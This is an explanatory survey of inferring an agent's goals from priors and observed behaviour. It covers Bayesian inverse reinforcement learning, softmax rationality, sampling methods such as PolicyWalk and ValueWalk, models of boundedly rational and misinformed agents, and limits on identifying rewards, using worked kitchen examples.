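# Inferring an agent's goals from prior knowledge and observed behaviour

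## The inference problem and its basic terms

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, and computer scientists have tried to build machines that do it since the late 1970s. An action can be ambiguous because it serves more than one goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a head chef sending a line cook to fetch two raw eggs, which helps equally with a frittata or a soufflé. A waiter who sees the eggs cannot tell from them which dish is coming. If the waiter knows that the restaurant sells nine frittatas for every soufflé, however, frittata is the better guess, based on the sales record alone.

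If the chef then separates the whites from the yolks, the waiter should consider a soufflé more likely than before. Given the nine-to-one record, the waiter can calculate exactly how much more likely after estimating a few numbers.

### Terms

The chef in this scene is the agent, who acts, and the waiter is the observer, who watches and infers. A reward function is a rule that gives each state of the world, or each action, a number for how much the agent values it. A goal is a simple case of a reward function. In Baker and colleagues' experimental mazes, every move reduced the agent's total reward slightly until it reached one particular place, so the agent did best by going there quickly.

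Most of the literature models the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents choices made one after another. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines an MDP as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Baker and colleagues give golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the probabilities describe where the ball may land, and each stroke has a reward of −1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

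Reinforcement learning starts with the rewards in such a model and finds a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer infers an unknown reward function from the agent's behaviour and a model of how the agent chooses. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but later work relaxed this assumption.

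In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to another agent. Inverse planning is one account of how that ability works. In this account, the observer uses a model of how a planning agent chooses its actions to infer which goal would have led to the observed behaviour.

Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, argues that IRL can serve as a formal model of theory of mind, and Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, treat the two as equivalent. They match closely for inferring goals, but less closely when beliefs are involved. The 2009 model of Baker and colleagues gives the agent a full view of its surroundings, so its beliefs always match reality. Only later did Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational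 quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, infer beliefs, desires and perceptions together. Jara-Ettinger also acknowledges that researchers disagree about what a reward function represents in a mind. Some have read it as a goal, some as a desire, and some as an intention tied to one context. A reward function written as a table of numbers over states is also poorly suited to representing desires that have structure, such as those of a person who enjoys coffee only after eating.

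### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum write the observer's task as follows:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gives to a goal before seeing the behaviour. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. The likelihood comes from a model of an agent that usually takes its better actions, with a rationality parameter β for how reliably it does so. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to one.

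Observed behaviour is usually a sequence of actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy throughout, so its choice of action depends only on its current state. The likelihood of the whole sequence is then the product of the likelihoods of the individual actions, each given the state in which it was taken.

A comparison of two goals makes the structure easier to see. Dividing the posterior of one goal by the posterior of the other gives the odds between them, and the rescaling constant, which is the same for both, cancels. (Ramachandran and Amir exploit the same convenience. Over a whole space of reward functions the constant is hard to compute, but their sampling algorithm needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points.) Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum. For goals g₁ and g₂, actions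 a₁ to aₙ and the states sₜ in which the agent took them:

log [P(g₁ | a₁…aₙ) / P(g₂ | a₁…aₙ)] = log [P(g₁) / P(g₂)] + Σₜ log [P(aₜ | sₜ, g₁) / P(aₜ | sₜ, g₂)]

Posterior log odds equal prior log odds plus the sum of the log likelihood ratios of the actions. Here is the sum at work in the kitchen, with invented likelihoods and natural logarithms:

| What the waiter sees | Probability if frittata | Probability if soufflé | Log likelihood ratio | Log odds of frittata so far | Probability of frittata |
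|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 2.2 | 90% |
| Chef sends for two eggs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Chef separates the whites | 0.05 | 0.60 | −2.5 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Chef takes down a deep, straight-sided dish | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.4 | −1.7 | 16% |

The eggs are not evidence for either goal. Separating them is twelve times as likely if the goal is a soufflé, which slightly outweighs the past record of nine to one against it. The dish then makes the goal clear enough for most purposes.

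Most methods combine prior knowledge with behaviour through this calculation. They differ in where the terms come from and in how they approximate the calculation when there are too many candidate goals to list. The formula has no separate setting for how far to trust the prior against the behaviour, because the terms already include that weighting. A confident prior makes the first term large, and an informative action has a likelihood ratio far from one. Correct weighting therefore means counting each term once. On these likelihoods, the waiter should give the frittata a probability of 16% after all three actions. A waiter who counts the sales record twice starts at odds of 81 to 1 in its favour and ends at 63%, while one who leaves the record out ends at 2%.

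Double counting is an easy mistake to make. If the waiter's idea of the chef's habits already includes the chef separating eggs this morning, treating that act as new evidence counts it twice. The same mistake happens when two actions follow from one decision but are treated as separate evidence. A chef who has separated eggs will put the whites in a bowl whatever the dish, so the likelihood ratio for that second step should be close to one.

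Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) point out in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* that an observer who assumes a single fixed goal should weigh early and late movements equally, and so should react slowly when the late ones conflict with the early ones. If the agent may change its mind, older actions should count for less. The 2009 paper therefore includes a probability that the agent switches goals after any given action. When this probability is zero, the model reduces to the fixed-goal sum above, and when it is near one, only the latest actions matter. The observer still applies Bayes' rule, but with a prior over sequences of goals.

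Before the observer has seen any behaviour, the sum in the formula is empty and the posterior equals the prior. This situation is called a cold start. A goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent does. If the chef is making meringue but meringue is not on the waiter's list, the waiter will use the evidence to conclude, with confidence, that the chef is making soufflé. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the observer's model and the real agent. Even when the list is complete, more observation does not always help, because some reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour.

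### Where the prior is kept

The waiter's nine-to-one odds came from a sales record. A stored prior is one that lasts from one occasion to the next, whatever its form. Jara-Ettinger argues that observers need such knowledge because actions alone don't provide enough information to determine how many costs and rewards are involved. Someone walking to a café may want coffee, company, or somewhere close enough to get back in time for a meeting. On this view, an observer needs to know what agents want in general, what they tend to want in a given setting, and what this particular agent wants.

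The most explicit form of prior knowledge is a distribution that a researcher writes by hand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat distribution over rewards when the observer knows nothing, and one with its peak at zero when most states probably have negligible reward. For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest are not, they propose a distribution with peaks at both ends of the scale. They also tested a more specific prior in simulated adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. Similar states in these games tend to have related rewards (whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent is picking up the treasure). With a prior that included this pattern, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with the uninformed ones.

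The starting guess about an agent's goals can come from statistics on other agents instead of the researcher's judgement. Arora and Doshi describe a self-driving car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. Recordings of earlier drivers on entry ramps show a typical driver's preferences for safety and speed, which can serve as the starting guess about the next driver.

A third form is the weights of a trained model, the numbers that training has adjusted. Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write twenty hypotheses about an agent's taste in restaurants and, in one variant, also supply the prior probabilities. This prior is a by-product of training on text rather than something a person wrote down, and the observer obtains it by prompting the model.

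A stated objective is a different kind of prior because it comes from someone who claims to know the goal. In the freeway example, an engineer might write a rule that gives +1 to any action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction and −1 to any action that increases the difference. Arora and Doshi note that this rule captures one aspect of a good merge but omits others, such as keeping a safe distance. An observer inferring the engineer's goal should give the rule considerable weight without treating it as complete.

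The remaining two forms concern individuals. A profile is a lasting record of one person, such as a note of what a regular customer orders. Human memory serves the same purpose but is less orderly. Jara-Ettinger gives the example of waiting in a coffee shop for a friend who does not come. She is scattered, so you think perhaps she lost track of time. Then you remember that the shop has a second branch next to her office, and conclude that she is probably waiting for you there. The remembered fact changes your conclusion without any new observation. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley and colleagues, 2022) includes remembering in its definition of social cognition, alongside processing and using information to explain and predict what people do.

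### Two routes to one problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, named the engineering version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, reproduce the original statement. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available. In control theory, Kalman had already posed a version for simple linear systems, which Boyd and colleagues solved in 1994, and economists had long tried to quantify the preferences of decision makers.

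In 2000, Ng and Russell published three algorithms for inferring reward functions, the last of which needed only a finite set of observed paths. Because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they used a rule of thumb that favours rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir replaced this rule with a prior over reward functions. They also proved that when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, and that policy is optimal, the 2000 algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior that peaks at zero, which means the earlier method had implicitly used a prior.

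Psychologists started from a principle that the philosopher Daniel Dennett stated in 1987: people expect an agent to choose the actions that best achieve its desires, given its beliefs. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues found that infants between six and twelve months old reason in a similar way about moving shapes. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could infer the likely third. These accounts were qualitative and could not predict how strongly a person would favour one goal over another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum made the predictions quantitative by borrowing the Markov decision process (MDP) from engineering. They compared inferring goals to vision, which researchers often describe as computer graphics in reverse. They also offered "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as alternative names for the task, citing Ng and Russell for the second.

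The two lines had already used the same approach two years earlier. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir published a posterior over what an agent wants, and so did Baker and colleagues. Both built it from a prior and a likelihood in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the agent. Arora and Doshi point out that Russell, when he introduced IRL, already had in mind using it to model human and animal behaviour.

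Ramachandran and Amir judged success differently from Baker and colleagues. Ramachandran and Amir generated agents whose true rewards they knew, then measured how far the recovered rewards were from the true ones and how well a policy based on the recovered rewards performed. Baker and colleagues compared their model's posterior with the judgements of people who watched the same animations. A model that reproduces human judgements perfectly will also reproduce people's mistakes about the agent, so it can meet the second standard without meeting the first.

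## How observed actions become evidence

The kitchen example used invented likelihoods. In practice the observer has to calculate them, which takes a model of how the agent chooses. Most researchers start from the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under reward function R if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A single step across a room earns no reward in itself, but it has a high Q-value if it brings the agent closer to something it wants. The denominator sums over all the actions available to the agent, so that the probabilities add up to one. When the rationality parameter β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the agent picks the best action more reliably.

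Economists arrived at the same formula separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the softmax rule matches the logit choice probabilities in their models of decisions made over time. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares the softmax agent with two others, one that always acts optimally and one that values some randomness along with reward. The same behaviour fits a different set of reward functions for each agent.

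Adding the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state leaves the formula's action probabilities unchanged, so an action is evidence only through how its Q-value compares with those of the alternatives. β and Q appear only as a product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β therefore means little until the observer fixes the scale of the rewards.

### Tea or coffee

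Suppose a guest in a kitchen wants either tea or coffee and, based on earlier visits, the odds are 4 to 1 for tea. The tea and coffee are at opposite ends of the room, so each step goes toward one or the other. A step toward the coffee is worth one unit more than a step toward the tea if the guest wants coffee, and one unit less if the guest wants tea.

At β = 1, a guest who wants coffee steps toward the coffee jar with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73, and a guest who wants tea does so with probability 0.27. The ratio of the two is e, about 2.7. For any β the ratio is e^β, so each step multiplies the odds for coffee by that amount. The probability that the guest wants tea then falls as follows:

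| Steps toward the coffee jar | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Each step adds β to the log odds of coffee over tea, which start at −log 4, or about −1.39, because the prior favours tea. Coffee becomes the better guess once the number of steps times β exceeds 1.39. That takes one step at β = 2, two at β = 1 and three at β = 0.5.

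β therefore sets how much behaviour counts against the prior. It does so as a claim about the agent, and the claim can be wrong. An observer who assumes β = 2 for a guest whose true value is 0.5 will put tea at 7% after two steps, when the right answer is 60%. Some researchers fix β in advance, some fit it to data, and some infer it together with the goal, in part to detect a wrong model. A single number may also be too crude, since people are more reliable in some situations than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces β with a function of the state, so that the same misstep can count for less where the agent is prone to error.

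### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

An observer can list the candidate goals when there are only two. But a reward function that assigns a separate number to each of a hundred states is a point in a hundred-dimensional space, which contains too many candidates to list. Ramachandran and Amir dealt with this by sampling from the posterior over reward functions.

Their calculation begins with a prior over reward functions. In most of the cases they consider, the reward of each state is an independent draw from the same distribution. The likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of each action. This assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy and is trying to collect reward rather than explore.

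To sample from the result they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of a space in proportion to its probability if it runs for long enough. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward functions:

1. Start at a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the new rewards. If it is not, update it. This usually takes only a few steps, because neighbouring reward functions tend to have similar optimal policies.
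4. Compare the posterior at the two points. If the new point is more probable, move there. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Return to step 2, and collect the reward functions visited along the way.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a flat prior over a suitably small range of rewards, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. They then tested the method on suboptimal simulated agents. One learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy. The other maximised its reward over a limited number of steps ahead. On problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value.

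### The mean and the peak of the posterior

The walk produces a large collection of reward functions, but an observer who wants to help or imitate the agent needs one policy. Ramachandran and Amir recommended averaging the collection and following the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in the rewards. They also proved that this policy loses the least value on average over the posterior. The single most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, has neither guarantee. A typical posterior in this problem has several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest.

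In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim showed that using the posterior mean of the reward can lead to a policy that contradicts the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always sends it back to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right everywhere. The observer sees the agent do this in every state, already knows the three middle rewards, and has a prior centred on the true values of the other two. Even so, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the return action in the leftmost state. With a flat prior, the policy is wrong in the two leftmost states. The MAP estimate, which is the most probable reward under the posterior,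 gives the right policy in both cases.

Under a softmax likelihood, the posterior mean can be a reward function for which the demonstrated policy is not optimal. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a convex region, so an average of points inside the region also lies inside it. The mean can fall outside only because the posterior also covers reward functions outside the region. A softmax agent sometimes makes mistakes, so even a perfect set of demonstrations does not rule those functions out. Each is less probable, but there are enough of them to move the mean out of the region.

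Choi and Kim's example is consistent with the earlier proof. If the observer's prior and β are right, the demonstrations may contain errors, and the policy based on the mean performs best on average. The MAP estimate suits an observer who has reason to think the demonstrations are correct, but a higher β would express the same confidence directly.

In Choi and Kim's larger tests, on grids of 576 and 1,024 squares, the MAP estimate led to better policies than the mean in every comparison that used the true prior, though sometimes by a small margin. With a flat prior, the mean was always closer to the true reward weights, but neither estimate consistently led to the better policy. The MAP estimate also took less computation, and they obtained it for problems with 576 and 1,024 unknown weights, where they reported no result for the mean. It remains in use. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of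 Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to infer the preferences of attackers on a computer network.

### Making the computation affordable

PolicyWalk is slow because the prior is about rewards while the likelihood needs Q-values. To get from rewards to Q-values, the observer has to solve the agent's whole planning problem, and PolicyWalk may have to do so thousands of times. The reverse calculation is much easier. Given the optimal Q-values, the reward of an action is what remains after subtracting the value of the best continuation:

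R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that may come next. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, ValueWalk, on this equation. ValueWalk proposes a set of Q-values, derives the rewards from them in one step, and applies the prior to the rewards and the likelihood to the Q-values. Because every part of this calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can also follow the slope of the posterior and take longer steps.

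ValueWalk and PolicyWalk sample from the same posterior, and their samples matched on a small grid, but ValueWalk is faster. With 9 states, PolicyWalk needed 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk needed 0.20. With 144 states, PolicyWalk needed 246 seconds and ValueWalk 0.77. Part of the gain came from ValueWalk's longer steps, since a version of PolicyWalk that also used them took 18 seconds. The rest came from working with Q-values. On standard control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours.

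A faster approach is variational inference, which fits a distribution of a fixed shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL (2021) took one to five minutes on the same control tasks, but it keeps a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its posterior over rewards too narrow. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the observer's uncertainty to choose which demonstration to request next. It found AVRIL's estimates too unreliable for this and used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

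Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). QVIRL trains a neural network to output a mean and spread for each Q-value and the correlations between Q-values, then derives the distribution over rewards from these. They compared the methods on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations on each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90% of states, ValueWalk's in 89% and AVRIL's in only 52%. QVIRL was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw screen images. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, its scores came close to those of a leading imitation method that provides no posterior.

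The comparison also showed that an approximation can distort the balance between prior and behaviour. AVRIL has a setting that controls how tightly its rewards must agree with its Q-values. With the same prior and β, setting it too low made the posterior fall back to the prior, as if the demonstrations hardly counted, while setting it too high shrank the posterior toward a single point.

These methods all keep the softmax likelihood. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also keeps it, and handles demonstrations from several agents with different aims by using a prior that lets the number of distinct reward functions grow with the data. In QVIRL's grid and Atari tests, the demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the softmax rule, so good calibration there doesn't show how well the method would work with agents that choose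 in some other way, as people often do.

### Several actions from one decision

The softmax likelihood treats each action as a separate choice, so an observer who relies on it counts the same evidence more than once when several actions follow from one decision. Suppose the guest decides only once where to go, and the better option is worth one unit more than the other. At β = 1, the probability of tea should be 0.60 after three steps, as it was after one, but an observer who counts three separate choices puts it at 0.17.

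People also repeat their choices. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows that the goal is to reach the office quickly, the softmax rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the four earlier walks as unrelated slips. An observer who doesn't know the goal may instead conclude that the person values something along route A, since four slips in a row are improbable, when the explanation could be a habit formed on the first day.

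To fix this, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies. In their model, the probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. One draw from this distribution fixes what the agent does in every state, so each action gives information about later ones. If the agent has taken route A for four days, the model predicts route A again. They tested the model on people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. It predicted the players' actions far better than the softmax rule did, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people. They assumed the reward was known in these tests, but hoped the model would also improve inferences about unknown rewards.

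Attention can link actions in a similar way. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others were absent. The driver settles on one such simplified picture, C, at the start and keeps it throughout. The likelihood of the drive is therefore

P(actions | bias) = Σ_C P(C | bias) × Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, C)

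The product over actions is inside the sum over pictures because the actions are independent only once the observer knows which picture the driver has in mind. Until then, each action is also evidence about the picture, and so about later actions.

In one driving scene simulated by Banerjee and colleagues, ice can make the car slip sideways into parked cars, and the best route avoids both ice patches. A driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice crosses the first patch, and one with a strong tendency crosses both. An observer who assumes that drivers pay full attention would think the second driver doesn't mind crashing. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover their biases from 125 drives each. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so high that even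 drivers who tended to ignore parked cars usually paid attention to them, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour.

### Mistakes in planning

The softmax rule also assumes that the agent plans perfectly, so its Q-values are optimal and it errs only when selecting an action. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the rule, acknowledges that the rule covers only unsystematic departures from the best action. Someone who leaves the house without a key makes a different kind of error, because they take each step deliberately but follow a flawed plan.

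Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the planning itself into the likelihood. Their agent searches ahead from its current state, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. The search has a random budget, which is seldom very small or very large, and it doesn't always explore the most promising option first. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found. It plans again only when it reaches the end of that plan or meets something unexpected. The observer therefore has to consider plans as well as goals:

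P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ_plans P(actions | plans) × P(plans | goal)

The sum has too many terms to compute in full. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with a set of weighted guesses, each a goal and a partial plan. When a new action arrives, the guesses that predicted it gain weight. The program extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. In a maze where an agent uses keys to reach one of three gems, the method started up in about 3 seconds, whereas a standard version of Bayesian IRL took 55 minutes and still failed to find a usable policy.

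The planning model and Bayesian IRL treat backtracking differently. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, walks on, and then turns back for a second key that it needs only for the blue gem. When the agent turned back, eight human observers judged the blue gem more likely than before, and the planning model also raised its probability. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow gem, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had given it the agent's full path in advance to help it find a policy. Under its softmax rule, an agent is fairly likely to undo earlier moves through noise, so turning back is weak evidence about the goal, whereas under the planning model an agent seldom turns back without a reason. Across ten such paths, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for the planning model and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

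Agreement with eight people is limited evidence, and the main accuracy tests used imperfect paths generated by the same planning model. A stricter test used paths from five human players. Three quarters of the way through a path, the model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze (chance would be 33%) and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks (chance would be 20%).

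Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, separated three sources of error. An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, plan too short a distance ahead, or carry out an action that it did not intend. Two of their examples show the softmax rule pointing to the wrong goal:

- An agent that wants a red gem spends its only key on the first of two doors and can no longer reach the gem. People recognise the goal as soon as the first door opens. Under the softmax rule, the red gem becomes less likely at that moment and the yellow one more likely, because yellow is now the only gem that the agent can reach without a key.
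- An agent that wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer". People see a misspelling. The softmax rule favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

The full model matched people's judgements closely, with correlations of 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling game. However, the softmax rule did slightly better in the maze when the only errors were slips of action. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the spelling game, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. Random noise explains small errors adequately, but it fails when a mistake lasts for many steps or cannot be reversed.

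The values of β that Alanqary and colleagues fitted suggest that a softmax rule loose enough to allow for long detours also weakens the evidence from every sensible move. In the maze, the best fit to people's judgements was a β of 0.125, the lowest value they tried, at which a one-unit difference in value changes the odds between two actions by only 13%. A model of the agent's planning can account for a detour and still use the rest of the path as evidence.

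Later work builds on these planners. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the agent follows the softmax rule but estimates its Q-values through a limited search, so β accounts for slips and the limited search accounts for poor foresight. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for robots that learn from a few demonstrations, allows for limited planning of both the order of subtasks and the path of each movement. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) instead infers the limits of the agent's planning, which an observer generally cannot recover by learning rewards alone.

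### What the agent believes

An agent can also plan well from false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. If the walker knew the shop was closed, the route doesn't show whether they like noodles. If they thought it was open, the noodle shop may have been their real destination. To account for false beliefs, the paper's model calculates the expected value of each action from the agent's beliefs, which the agent updates as it goes. The model then applies the softmax rule to these expected values, and the observer infers the agent's beliefs and preferences together.

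They treat temptation in the same way. Their agent divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay before it arrives and k measures impatience. It may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then prefer the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. One version of the agent doesn't foresee these changes, so it sets out for the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another version foresees them and takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop, which gives a second explanation of the walk past the noodle shop.

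In one test of Evans and colleagues' model, an agent chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three. The model allows for temptation, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. An observer who ignores temptation would conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts and treat the other choice as noise. The model's probability for the café rises as the prior probability of random error falls.

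Allowing for false beliefs can also limit how much an observer learns about a goal from behaviour. Suppose the guest in the kitchen knows where the coffee is, but there is an even chance that the guest wrongly believes the tea is kept beside it. A guest who wants tea and holds this belief will walk toward the coffee jar just as readily as one who wants coffee. At β = 1, the probability that the guest wants tea is now 0.73 after one step, 0.69 after two and 0.68 after three, and it never falls below two thirds. Each step makes it less likely that the guest wants tea and knows where it is, but does not help the observer distinguish a misinformed tea drinker from a coffee drinker. To do that, the observer needs evidence about the belief, such as whether the guest was in the room when someone last put the tea away.

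## What further observation cannot settle

Evidence about the guest's beliefs can separate a misinformed tea drinker from a coffee drinker. Other questions stay open whatever the guest does, because two reward functions can give every possible action the same probability. Each action's likelihood ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so for any number of actions:

P(R₁ | a₁…aₙ) / P(R₂ | a₁…aₙ) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

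If two rewards predict the same behaviour in every situation an observer sees, an observer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 between them will still have those odds after years of watching.

### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. If the observer assumes only that the agent acts optimally, this reward fits any behaviour, because every action is equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any other constant reward does the same. The softmax rule removes this particular problem. A softmax agent with zero reward acts at random, so that explanation soon becomes improbable when a guest walks straight to the coffee jar.

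An observer who doesn't know β cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the behaviour the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to treat an agent with an unexpected level of randomness as one with a rescaled reward. The observer can still infer which drink the guest prefers, but cannot compare how much two guests want coffee.

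Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious case in 1999, potential-based shaping. It starts by giving each state any number Φ(s), its potential, and then changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the kitchen table and 0 everywhere else. Walking to the table adds 9 to the guest's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the moment of setting out, so the two cancel. If the guest stays instead, each further step subtracts 1 forever, which also comes to 9 after discounting. The new reward function seems to describe someone who values arriving at the table, yet it predicts the same behaviour as the old one.

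Cao and colleagues worked out how much of the reward function remains undetermined even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy. They studied an agent that values some randomness along with reward. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function fits the policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so 100 remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for situations the agent never reaches also remain unknown.

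*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimator can separate the two rewards, because the data have the same distribution under both. Researchers often adopt a convention that selects one reward function from each indistinguishable set, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. The convention makes the answer unique but provides no evidence that it is true. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, even adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the guest can end the episode by leaving the kitchen, an extra unit of reward per step gives the guest a reason to stay.

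### When the ambiguity matters

Often the observer can ignore this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the observer knows β, a softmax agent's policy determines its reward function up to two kinds of change. These are potential-based shaping and any redistribution of an action's reward among its possible outcomes that keeps the average the same. The reward functions that remain all rank policies in the same order, so an observer who wants to help the guest in this kitchen can use any of them.

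The behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally shows which actions are best but not how the others compare. A softmax agent reveals more because it makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is.

The ambiguity becomes serious when the observer uses the inferred reward in a different setting. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change, even slightly, the largest distance between two rewards that fit the same behaviour is always 1. So whatever the true reward is, some reward that fits the behaviour equally well is at least about half the scale away from it.

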